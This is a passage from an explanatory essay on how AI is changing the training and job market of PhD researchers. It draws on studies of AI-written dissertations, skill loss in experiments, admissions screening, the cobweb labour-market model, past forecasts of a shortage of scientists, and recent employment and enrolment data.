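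Many students have since handed over at least some of the writing to AI. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, studied about 226,000 people who earned American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to May 2026. They ran every dissertation's abstract through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and confirmed in a sample of complete dissertations that those with AI-written abstracts usually had AI writing in the main text too.

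No AI writing was detected in dissertations from before 2023, but it was detected in 29 per cent of those from 2026. *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026) gives the figures in between as 1.7 per cent in 2023 and 18.8 per cent in 2025. Mathematics and computer science had the highest rate, at 36 per cent. Pangram judged 90 per cent of the flagged abstracts to be entirely AI-written, so most of these students had done more than correct their grammar. Fewer than 5 per cent of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI.

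The habit extends beyond American scientists. Weinberg's *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (2026) reports that the same team found AI writing in 11.1 per cent of the 2026 philosophy dissertations they had analysed by October. According to Cursor's *RTL* (2026), a Dutch broadcaster found chatbot text in nearly 60 per cent of the past year's master's theses.

Gross and colleagues also looked up the graduates' later jobs on LinkedIn. Among people with a first degree from the United States, those with AI-written abstracts were 17 per cent less likely to enter academia and 16 per cent more likely to enter industry than others from the same programme and year. If AI writing had left these students less capable, universities might have been less willing to hire them.

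But Gross himself suggests that students who plan to leave academia use AI more because nobody will judge them on their dissertation. Even a small difference in use would be enough to explain the result. Suppose half of all students plan an academic career and 28 per cent of them use AI to write, compared with 36 per cent of the others. AI users would then be 17 per cent less likely than non-users to enter academia, even if AI had no effect on anyone's ability or career. The study is good evidence that students are giving up a traditional part of their training, but very weak evidence that doing so harms them.

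Gross and colleagues think scientists might lose some useful thinking if AI does their writing, because people often discover gaps in their logic when they try to write an argument down. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* sets out the opposite view, that the loss would be small because scientists do enough useful thinking outside writing.

#### Experiments on skill without AI

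Experiments can examine this more directly by giving only some people AI and later testing everyone without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this in 2025 with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower in the exam that followed. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints written by teachers and withheld the answers, solved 127 per cent more practice problems than the group without AI and did about as well in the exam.

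The tutor therefore avoided the damage, but the students' extra success in practice did not make them better at mathematics. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) makes the same distinction in a theoretical model, which separates a person's unaided ability from the work they can do only with AI. The model treats AI as harmless if it tutors or checks people who still have to do the reasoning.

Adults learning professional skills show a similar pattern. In an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library they had never used. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant about concepts scored much higher than those who let it write the code.

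Experienced people may lose skills as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors whose clinics had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, these doctors found growths that can become cancerous in 28 per cent of patients before the change and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so the patients or the workload may also have changed.

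In a frequently cited experiment, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays. Most of those who used a language model could not quote from their own essays afterwards, and they did worse than others when they later wrote without it. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence because the experiment was small and short, and neuroscientists disagree about what the brain recordings mean.

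All of these experiments measure how well people do familiar kinds of task. They give good reason to worry about careless use of AI in training, but none follows researchers for the several years it takes to develop research judgement, so we can't estimate from them how much of that judgement would be lost.

### Finding the people who will excel

Even if teaching were perfect, someone would still have to choose whom to teach. Suppose research ability follows a normal distribution. On average, the best of 10,000 people drawn at random will be 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000 and 2.51 for the best of 100. If each standard deviation doubled the value of someone's research, the work of the best of 10,000 would be two and a half times as valuable as that of the best of 100.

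Universities screen applicants, and a good early screen makes a large intake less necessary. The table gives the expected ability of the best person trained when there are 10,000 candidates. The correlation measures how well the screen predicts eventual ability, from 0 for a useless screen to 1 for a perfect one.

| People trained | Random choice | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
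| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.54 | 3.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.00 | 3.54 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a country could train a tenth as many people and its best expert would be almost as good. But suppose it needs 100 experts. If it trains everyone and then picks the best 100, they average 2.7. If it uses the same screen to choose 1,000 trainees and later picks the best 100 of those, they average 2.4. If it uses the screen to choose only 100 trainees, they average 1.3. Training only as many people as the country needs therefore lowers the average much more than training ten times as many.

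This example favours a large intake in one respect, because it assumes that someone can identify the best 100 after their training. Several years of work should reveal much more about a trainee than an application does, but experts often disagree about which research questions are good.

#### How well admissions predict research success

Test scores predict research output poorly. In 2001, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues combined decades of American studies of the Graduate Record Examinations, which many doctoral programmes then required. Scores predicted students' grades reasonably well, but their correlation with research output was only about 0.1 for the general tests and 0.2 for tests in a student's own subject. The 0.2 column in the table is therefore realistic for a university that relies on tests.

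People who have worked with a student may know more about the student's research potential. In 2017 Joshua Hall and colleagues at the University of North Carolina compared the applications of 280 biomedical PhD students with the papers they later published. Test scores, grades and interview ratings didn't distinguish the most productive students from the least productive, but recommendation letters did. This is consistent with using pre-doctoral research jobs as long trials.

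These studies probably understate how well admissions work, because they include only students who got in and leave out the weak applicants whom committees were right to reject. Counting papers also misses the rare student who publishes little but transforms a field. How many students a country needs to admit depends on the correlation between a committee's overall judgement and eventual research ability, and nobody knows what that correlation is.

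AI may make early screening worse, because universities can now learn less about people from the polished code, essays and even theses they submit. Universities can still use supervised exams and long interviews, but these mostly test codified knowledge, and interviews did not help in the North Carolina data. AI could also make it easier to give more people a trial. If a student with AI can attempt a small research project in a month, a university could watch a thousand people do one before choosing whom to train for years.

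### Other ways to train experts

Some people think that juniors can learn from AI's work instead of doing the routine work themselves. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a possible call-centre career that starts with handling customers alongside AI, then moves on to difficult cases, quality checks and eventually designing the AI's conversations. Trainees would see far more cases this way. But recognising a subtle mistake takes some of the judgement they are supposed to be learning. Companies may also prefer to hire fewer juniors and hope to find experienced people elsewhere.

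AI tutors can probably shorten the time trainees spend learning codified knowledge. In a randomised trial of 194 physics students at Harvard, published by Gregory Kestin and colleagues in 2025, students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a well-taught class. The lesson covered established physics, where the tutor's designers knew the right answers. There is no comparable evidence that an AI tutor can teach someone when to abandon an experiment.

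Simulated practice may help trainees gain tacit knowledge. American regulators require nuclear plant operators to train regularly in simulators, because operators of automated plants rarely handle a real emergency. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cites this in support of deliberate training for software engineers, and describes a team that gives newcomers small tasks without explaining how to do them. The tasks get larger, and eventually the newcomers have to find a problem themselves. A research group could similarly ask students to predict the results of finished experiments before seeing them. Such exercises give quick feedback on whether an experiment will work, but not on whether it addresses a worthwhile question.

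Students could also start on harder problems. Luis Rayo argues in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that universities should teach general principles from several disciplines, so that graduates are worth more than AI from their first day at work. In the simplified model, this means getting students above AI's floor before an employer has to pay for them. But the floor keeps rising. If a university redesigns a four-year course around what AI can't do today, AI will probably be able to do much of it by the time the first students graduate.

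If trainees' work no longer pays for their training, the money has to come from elsewhere. Trainees could accept lower pay for longer afterwards, but they would then bear more of the cost. Garicano suggests that competing companies could share the cost, citing Singapore, where the government refunds up to 90 per cent of wages while firms provide certified training. Public funders could give more of their money directly to students as fellowships, so that a place no longer depended on whether a professor needed an assistant. Weinberg warns that university managers may instead ask why they should fund years of work on a dissertation that AI could help finish in months.

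If a mathematics PhD costs $500,000, as the unnamed Dartmouth professor estimates, training 1,000 people instead of 100 costs an extra $450 million. In the table, this raises the ability of the best person by 0.54 standard deviations if the screen's correlation is 0.2, and by 0.22 if it is 0.5. One major discovery could repay the money many times over, as long as the people who could make it stay ahead of AI long enough after their training.

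## How many PhDs are trained and what jobs they find

The number of PhDs trained in the United States depends on research grants, teaching needs, visas and what students want to do, not on an estimate of how many researchers the country will need. People who start a PhD reach the job market at least five years later, and AI could change the demand for researchers much faster than that.

### How the number is set

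American universities awarded 58,131 research doctorates in the year to June 2024, 79 per cent of them in science and engineering. The figure comes from *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, an annual report by the government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The number has grown by an average of 3 per cent a year since 1958, with a few declines.

Grants explain much of this growth. A principal investigator takes on a student to get work done over the next few years, and the student's later job prospects hardly affect that decision. The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) cites a 1995 study by Massy and Goldman, who saw this as an important reason why universities produced more PhDs than they could employ. If a professor trains one PhD every two years for 30 years, and the number of professorships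 stays the same, only one of those 15 can become a professor.

AI could reverse this. If agents do students' research work, principal investigators might take on fewer students even while companies want more PhDs. A fall in admissions is therefore poor evidence that society needs fewer researchers.

Teaching works in a similar way. A department that always needs 40 teaching assistants, each of whom teaches for two years out of five, has to have 100 students enrolled and admit 20 a year. If AI took over half of the marking and tutoring, the department could admit 10 a year.

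Fellowships depend less on the need for labour, but most don't follow forecasts either. The *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group*, an older federal document, says the government uses them to reward outstanding people. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, did not use formal projections to allocate its training grants, although the National Institutes of Health (NIH) did.

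Foreign students account for nearly all the recent growth in new science PhD students. NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) shows that about 27,000 Americans and permanent residents started full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health in both 2017 and 2023, while the number of new students on temporary visas rose from 18,275 to 23,204. That number fell by 31 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic closed borders, and recovered a year later.

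The number of PhDs trained also depends on how many people want to do one. In Japan, the number of new doctoral students peaked in 2003 and fell by about a fifth over the next two decades. This decline began well before AI could write a paper. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (Powell, 2026) reports that fewer young researchers now plan an academic career or a career in the United States, and that more doubt the value of a PhD. Powell links this to changes in research funding and in policy towards international students.

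### The cobweb model

The delay between starting a PhD and finding a job can make a market swing between shortage and glut. When pay is high, many students enter the field. They graduate at about the same time, which pushes pay down. Few students then enter, and some years later there is a shortage. The economist Richard Freeman described this cycle for physicists in *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (1975) and for engineers in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). On a graph of supply and demand, the path of pay looks like a cobweb.

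Let x be the percentage by which pay is above its long-run level. If pay is 1 per cent higher, b per cent more students enter the field and employers want to hire d per cent fewer graduates. When those students graduate, pay has to change until employers will hire them all, so

x (next cohort) = −(b/d) · x (this cohort).

If b is 0.8 and d is 1, pay that is 20 per cent too high today will be 16 per cent too low in five years and 13 per cent too high in ten. The swings die out as long as b is smaller than d.

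With the same values, suppose AI permanently reduces the number of new PhDs that employers want by 10 per cent at any given level of pay. Pay drops by 10 per cent at once, because the students are already in training. The drop discourages others from starting a PhD, so five years later pay is only 2 per cent below its old level, and the students who stayed away would have graduated into quite a good market. After ten years pay is 8.4 per cent below its old level, and it eventually settles at 5.6 per cent below.

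Freeman's model assumes that students expect today's pay to last. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that the number of engineering students responds strongly to career prospects, but a model in which students try to predict future demand fits the American data reasonably well. Immigration also shortens the cycle. The National Academies' *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains that employers can hire an engineer on a temporary visa within about a year, without waiting for a student to qualify.

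PhD graduates who can't find a permanent job often take a postdoc while they wait, so a glut of PhDs may mean more years in temporary posts rather than unemployment.

### A famous forecast of missing scientists

Students who look ahead need forecasts, and past forecasts of the demand for scientists have been bad. The best-known one came from the NSF's policy analysts in 1987. *Review Process for the National Science Foundation's Science and Engineering Pipeline Study* (Wells, 1992), a statement to Congress by the government's audit office, gives the original figure as a cumulative "shortfall" of 692,000 bachelor's degrees (not PhDs) between 1985 and 2010. Later drafts put it at 675,000, the number most accounts quote.

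Peter House, the chief analyst, explained the method to Mervis in *Analysts Debunk Idea Of Scientist Shortage, Citing Defects In Current Economic Models*. The number of Americans of college age was falling, and the share who took degrees in natural science or engineering had been stable for three decades. Multiplying the two gave the expected number of degrees. The "shortfall" of about 28,000 degrees a year was the gap between this number and the earlier level. The calculation didn't include an estimate of how many scientists employers would want.

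The figure became more alarming as people repeated it. Marr's *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s* transcribes an exhibit from a congressional hearing that traced one newspaper story to its source.

| Source | Claim |
|---|---|
| NSF working drafts | 540,000 too few people with bachelor's degrees by 2000, and 675,000 by 2006 |
| Congressional task force, 1988 | Up to 560,000 too few science and engineering professionals by 2010 |
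| *Chronicle of Higher Education*, 1989 | 560,000 too few scientists and engineers by 2000 |
| Women's College Coalition press release, 1989 | About 750,000 too few by 2000 |
| *Frederick Post*, a Maryland newspaper, 1990 | A "shortage" of 750,000 by 2000 |

Hardly anyone outside the NSF had checked the study. The NSF named nine people as reviewers, but eight of them told the auditors that they had given no formal comments, and the ninth couldn't remember. NSF officials replied that by "review" they had meant "professional interaction". Mervis reports in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* that a congressional committee also investigated whether politics had influenced the prediction.

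According to West (1994), experts told the committee in April 1992 that the shortage "has never materialized" and that many fields had too many trained people. The National Research Council gives several reasons. There was a recession, and the end of the Cold War reduced defence research. Congress abolished mandatory retirement, so older professors kept their posts longer. The forecasts also ignored that employers respond to scarcity by raising pay, hiring from abroad or recruiting from other fields. INET's *How the U.S. New Economy Business Model has devalued science & engineering PhDs* quotes Eric Weinstein's stronger claim that long-term labour shortages "do not happen naturally in market economies".

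Many people who started a PhD in the late 1980s because they expected plenty of jobs were badly disappointed. More new PhDs graduated without a job, and the number of postdocs grew quickly, especially in biology. Massy and Goldman then predicted a large surplus of PhDs in most fields, but their model also left out pay.

In 2000 the National Research Council concluded that nobody had produced accurate forecasts of the demand for PhD scientists, and advised the NSF to stop issuing official ones. One reason was a possible conflict of interest, because an agency that funds science benefits when people expect a shortage of scientists. Similar conflicts affect predictions about AI, since companies that sell it gain if people believe it can replace researchers, and universities have the opposite interest.

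The National Research Council also cites the economist Johnson, who counted at least ten outside factors that determine how many professionals employers hire and what they pay them. Only two or three of these, mainly the age of the population, can be predicted 20 years ahead. The claim that a few top experts will be enough depends on how technology will change, which Johnson lists among the unpredictable factors.

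### What new PhDs do next

Most new PhDs don't become professors. In 2024, 33,765 people left American universities with a doctorate and a definite job or postdoc in the United States, according to NCSES's *Postgraduation trends*. About 39 per cent were going into postdocs, 24 per cent into other university jobs, 24 per cent into industry and the rest mostly into government and nonprofits.

Among new PhDs whose first job was not a postdoc, the share employed by universities fell from 56 per cent in 2004 to 40 per cent in 2024, while industry's share more than doubled to 40 per cent. In mathematics and statistics, the university share fell from 73 to 39 per cent. Most of this shift happened before generative AI existed.

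In science and engineering, 70 per cent of the 2024 graduates who answered the question had a definite job or postdoc. The share fell in every broad field between 2023 and 2024. The table combines several of the agency's percentages to estimate what happened to each 100 new PhDs. The estimate assumes that people who moved abroad took the same mix of jobs and postdocs as those who stayed.

| Field | Any definite post, 2023 → 2024 | Industry job, 2023 → 2024 | Postdoc, 2023 → 2024 |
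|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and biomedicine | 68 → 63 | 18 → 12 | 39 → 41 |
| Physical sciences | 73 → 67 | 31 → 21 | 34 → 37 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 78 → 72 | 29 → 20 | 31 → 31 |
| Engineering | 74 → 70 | 41 → 33 | 22 → 25 |
| Computer science | 78 → 76 | 44 → 37 | 15 → 19 |
| Social sciences | 75 → 74 | 12 → 10 | 21 → 21 |

Almost all of the decline was in industry. The chance of an industry job fell by about a third in biology, the physical sciences and mathematics, but by about a sixth in computer science. University posts other than postdocs became slightly more common in most of these fields, and rose from about 13 to 16 per 100 in mathematics.

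AI is an unlikely explanation for this decline. These people graduated between July 2023 and June 2024, well over a year before coding agents spread among researchers. If chatbots had been replacing PhDs, computer scientists should have had more trouble finding jobs than biologists, although companies also hire computer scientists to build AI. The cuts to federal research funding can't explain the decline either, because they began in 2025. The more obvious cause is that technology and biotechnology companies were hiring less after their pandemic boom.

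The 2024 figures weren't especially bad by past standards. The overall share with a definite post was the same as in 2004. In biology it was 63 per cent, up from 57 per cent in 2014, although a change to the survey question in 2017 may explain some of the difference. People without a definite post may have found one soon after they answered the survey.

More recent data exist only for a few subjects. The American Political Science Association's *Students on the Job Market* covers 181 people who looked for jobs in 2024–25. A smaller share found one than in previous years. A little over a third took a tenure-track post (one that can become permanent), and nearly half took another kind of university post. About 13 per cent left academia, fewer than in recent years. That is about 24 people, too few to draw conclusions about employers outside universities.

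Demand for people with economics PhDs also seems to be falling, according to INET's opinion piece *Labor Day 2025 the Great Crash of the Economists* (2025). Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz are known for the theory that new technology raises demand for highly skilled workers, which implies that AI should raise demand for economists from top departments. The piece suggests that if demand for them is falling, economists may no longer count as highly skilled. But universities and government agencies were also short of money in 2025, which would reduce hiring whether or not AI could do economics.

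A few AI researchers are in the opposite position. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, mention that Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. They warn that such pay draws experts out of universities. It may also draw students into the field. The number of computer science doctorates rose by 11 per cent between 2023 and 2024, and people who start one now because of today's salaries will graduate in the early 2030s. By then, AI may be doing much of the research on AI, which would be an extreme case of Freeman's glut.

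### Cuts in funding and admissions

The number of people starting full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health fell by 9.9 per cent between 2024 and 2025. If about 50,000 people start in a normal year, as in 2023, that is about 5,000 fewer. But the total number of doctoral students grew by 0.9 per cent, because new students still outnumbered those who left.

The decline probably continued in 2026. If new enrolment fell by 15 per cent, as admissions did at the 55 universities in the survey mentioned earlier, about 23 per cent fewer people started a PhD that year than in 2024. Most of the 2026 entrants would graduate around 2031. Even if AI has reduced demand for new PhDs by 15 per cent by then, employers could find too few American-trained candidates.

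Funding cuts are large enough to explain a fall of this size. *Here's what the 2025 R&D job market actually looks like* (Buntz, 2025) cites an estimate that the Trump administration froze or ended about 5,300 NIH and NSF grants during 2025. About 3,800 were still frozen or ended that November, with about $3 billion unspent. At $500,000 per PhD, the Dartmouth professor's estimate for mathematics, that money could have paid for 6,000 students. The real number would have been lower, because grants also cover postdocs, technicians and equipment. But departments that are unsure about future grants can also admit fewer students than they can currently afford.

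The cuts also reduced the number of jobs. The government dismissed more than 1,000 recently hired employees at the NIH and about 1,300 people at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Life science companies announced 128 rounds of layoffs in the first half of 2025, 32 per cent more than a year earlier. Public and private employers of biologists were therefore cutting jobs at the same time, regardless of any effect AI had.

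The effect of visas is clearer among master's students. The number of full-time master's students on temporary visas fell by 26 per cent, from 150,855 in 2024 to 112,205 in 2025, while the number who were Americans or permanent residents rose by 7.5 per cent. If students had been avoiding graduate school because they expected AI to make their degree worthless, enrolment among Americans should have fallen too. Some Americans may have enrolled because they couldn't find a good job, and AI could have contributed to that, but this would be an effect on jobs for people with first degrees.

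### Research-support jobs

The strongest claims that AI is already eliminating research jobs come from researchers who use it. In February 2026, Nature's *AI is threatening science jobs. Which ones are most at risk?* drew on interviews with more than four dozen such researchers in universities and companies. Many said AI was already reducing demand for people who write research code or do basic data analysis, work often done by graduate students, postdocs or staff without a graduate degree. Xuanhe Zhao, a mechanical engineer at MIT, said the obsolescence of some basic roles "is not even in the future". The interviewees considered laboratory work and senior project leadership safer.

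These accounts are worth taking seriously because they come from the people who make hiring decisions. But the article includes no count of jobs, and researchers who use AI may be more impressed by it than others are. A professor who no longer needs a programmer might also spend the money on a laboratory technician, which would leave the number of jobs unchanged.

Some researchers expect AI to match postdocs soon. According to *Science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz judged an AI to be about as good as a second-year graduate student at Harvard and thought it might rival a postdoc within another 12 months. Goh and colleagues are more optimistic about bioinformatics, which uses computers to analyse biological data. *Fewer Rungs on the Ladder* (2026), a blog post about their work, reports their argument that AI will move people up to designing experiments and interpreting results. That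 may be true of the people who stay, but a group that needed one person to design experiments and four to analyse the data won't necessarily need five people to design experiments.

Rao (2026) predicts in *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* that the postdoc will probably disappear as a profession. Rao, an astrophysicist at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai, argues that postdocs mostly do routine work that AI can do, so senior researchers will have no reason to hire them and young researchers will have no reason to take the job. Rao expects the same to happen next to PhD students. People will instead learn research in posts that can become permanent, and may earn their PhDs there.

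Rao welcomes this because astrophysics has far more postdocs than permanent academic posts. If 100 postdocs compete for 20 permanent posts, abolishing the postdoc positions would remove 100 temporary jobs but would not necessarily remove any permanent ones. Universities would also lose the period in which they find out which researchers deserve the permanent posts.

The essay has no data on hiring, and one of its main examples is weak. Rao cites a recent paper on the star system Cygnus X-3 as proof that a senior scientist can now work without students or postdocs, but the paper's author thanked the AI systems only for help with editing and formatting. Rao also assumes that AI can write papers but can't do original astrophysics. If it can do both, the permanent posts are at risk too.

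Losing postdoc positions would affect most fields immediately. In biology, for example, 41 of every 100 new PhDs took one in 2024, more than three times as many as went into industry.

### The way out into data science

A PhD in physics or mathematics used to be less risky than one would expect from the number of professorships, because people who left research could get jobs that used their data analysis skills. Rao argues that AI is now taking away this option, and that astrophysicists whose only other skill is basic data analysis will struggle to find other work.

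Buntz cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that the number of data scientists would grow by 34 per cent between 2024 and 2034, with about 23,400 openings a year. But Cory Stahle, an economist at Indeed, described "a surplus of highly skilled workers just as employer demand recedes". Stahle attributed the surplus to popular training programmes in data science, which fits the cobweb model. Physicists who want these jobs now have to compete with people who trained specifically for them, and would have to even if AI couldn't analyse data.

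If PhD graduates could no longer get data science jobs, the number of researchers could fall even if AI didn't affect any research jobs. In May 2024, median pay was $112,590 for data scientists and $78,980 in life, physical and social science occupations. Suppose one in five PhD students gets the research career they want and the other four become data scientists. If those four earned the lower median instead, the average student's expected pay would drop by about $27,000 a year. Some people who would have made excellent researchers would then choose another career rather than start a PhD.

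### Telling the causes apart

AI, funding cuts, visa policy and the downturns in technology and biotechnology could each leave a new PhD without a job, but they are likely to affect different people at different times.

| Cause | Who it should affect most | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and biotechnology downturns | People who want industry jobs | 2022 |
| Federal funding cuts | People in grant-funded fields in the United States | Early 2025 |
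| Visa policy | Foreign students | 2025 |
| AI agents | People who mostly write code and analyse data, in every country | Late 2025 |

Comparing whole fields won't separate these causes very well. Mathematics and biology differ in their exposure to AI, but also in how much they depend on grants, companies and foreign students. Fields can also shrink for other reasons. *New Data Shows Steep Decline in Humanities Ph.D.s* (Sanchez, 2026) reports a study that found 49 per cent fewer humanities dissertations than in 2015. Much of that decline must have happened before ChatGPT. The official number of doctorates in all subjects outside science and engineering fell by only 15 per cent in 20 years, so the study may cover a narrower group of subjects.

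A better comparison is between people in the same field who do different work. Computational and laboratory biologists depend on the same funding agencies and often work in the same departments. If AI is replacing researchers, job advertisements should have fallen further for computational biologists than for laboratory biologists since late 2025. Suppose they fell by 25 per cent for computational biologists and 15 per cent for laboratory biologists. The cuts and the biotechnology downturn could explain the shared 15 per cent fall, and AI would be a plausible cause of the other 10 percentage points.

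The technology downturn could still distort the result, because computational biologists can also work for technology companies. Looking only at advertisements for university posts would help, since technology companies don't hire for those. Repeating the comparison in countries that haven't cut research funding would show whether the extra 10 points are specific to the United States. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) shows that such international comparisons are feasible. It describes an analysis of hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries, which found that advertisements for occupations with many tasks AI can automate fell by an average of 6.1 per cent after ChatGPT's release. The study covers ordinary jobs such as data entry, but researchers could apply the same method to postdocs and research programmers.

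The next two editions of the American survey of new PhDs should also help. The 2025 edition will cover those who graduated between July 2024 and June 2025, when the funding cuts had begun but few researchers used AI agents. The 2026 edition will cover the following year, when agents spread. If graduates from computational fields do much worse in the second year relative to those from laboratory fields, AI will be a more convincing explanation than it is now.
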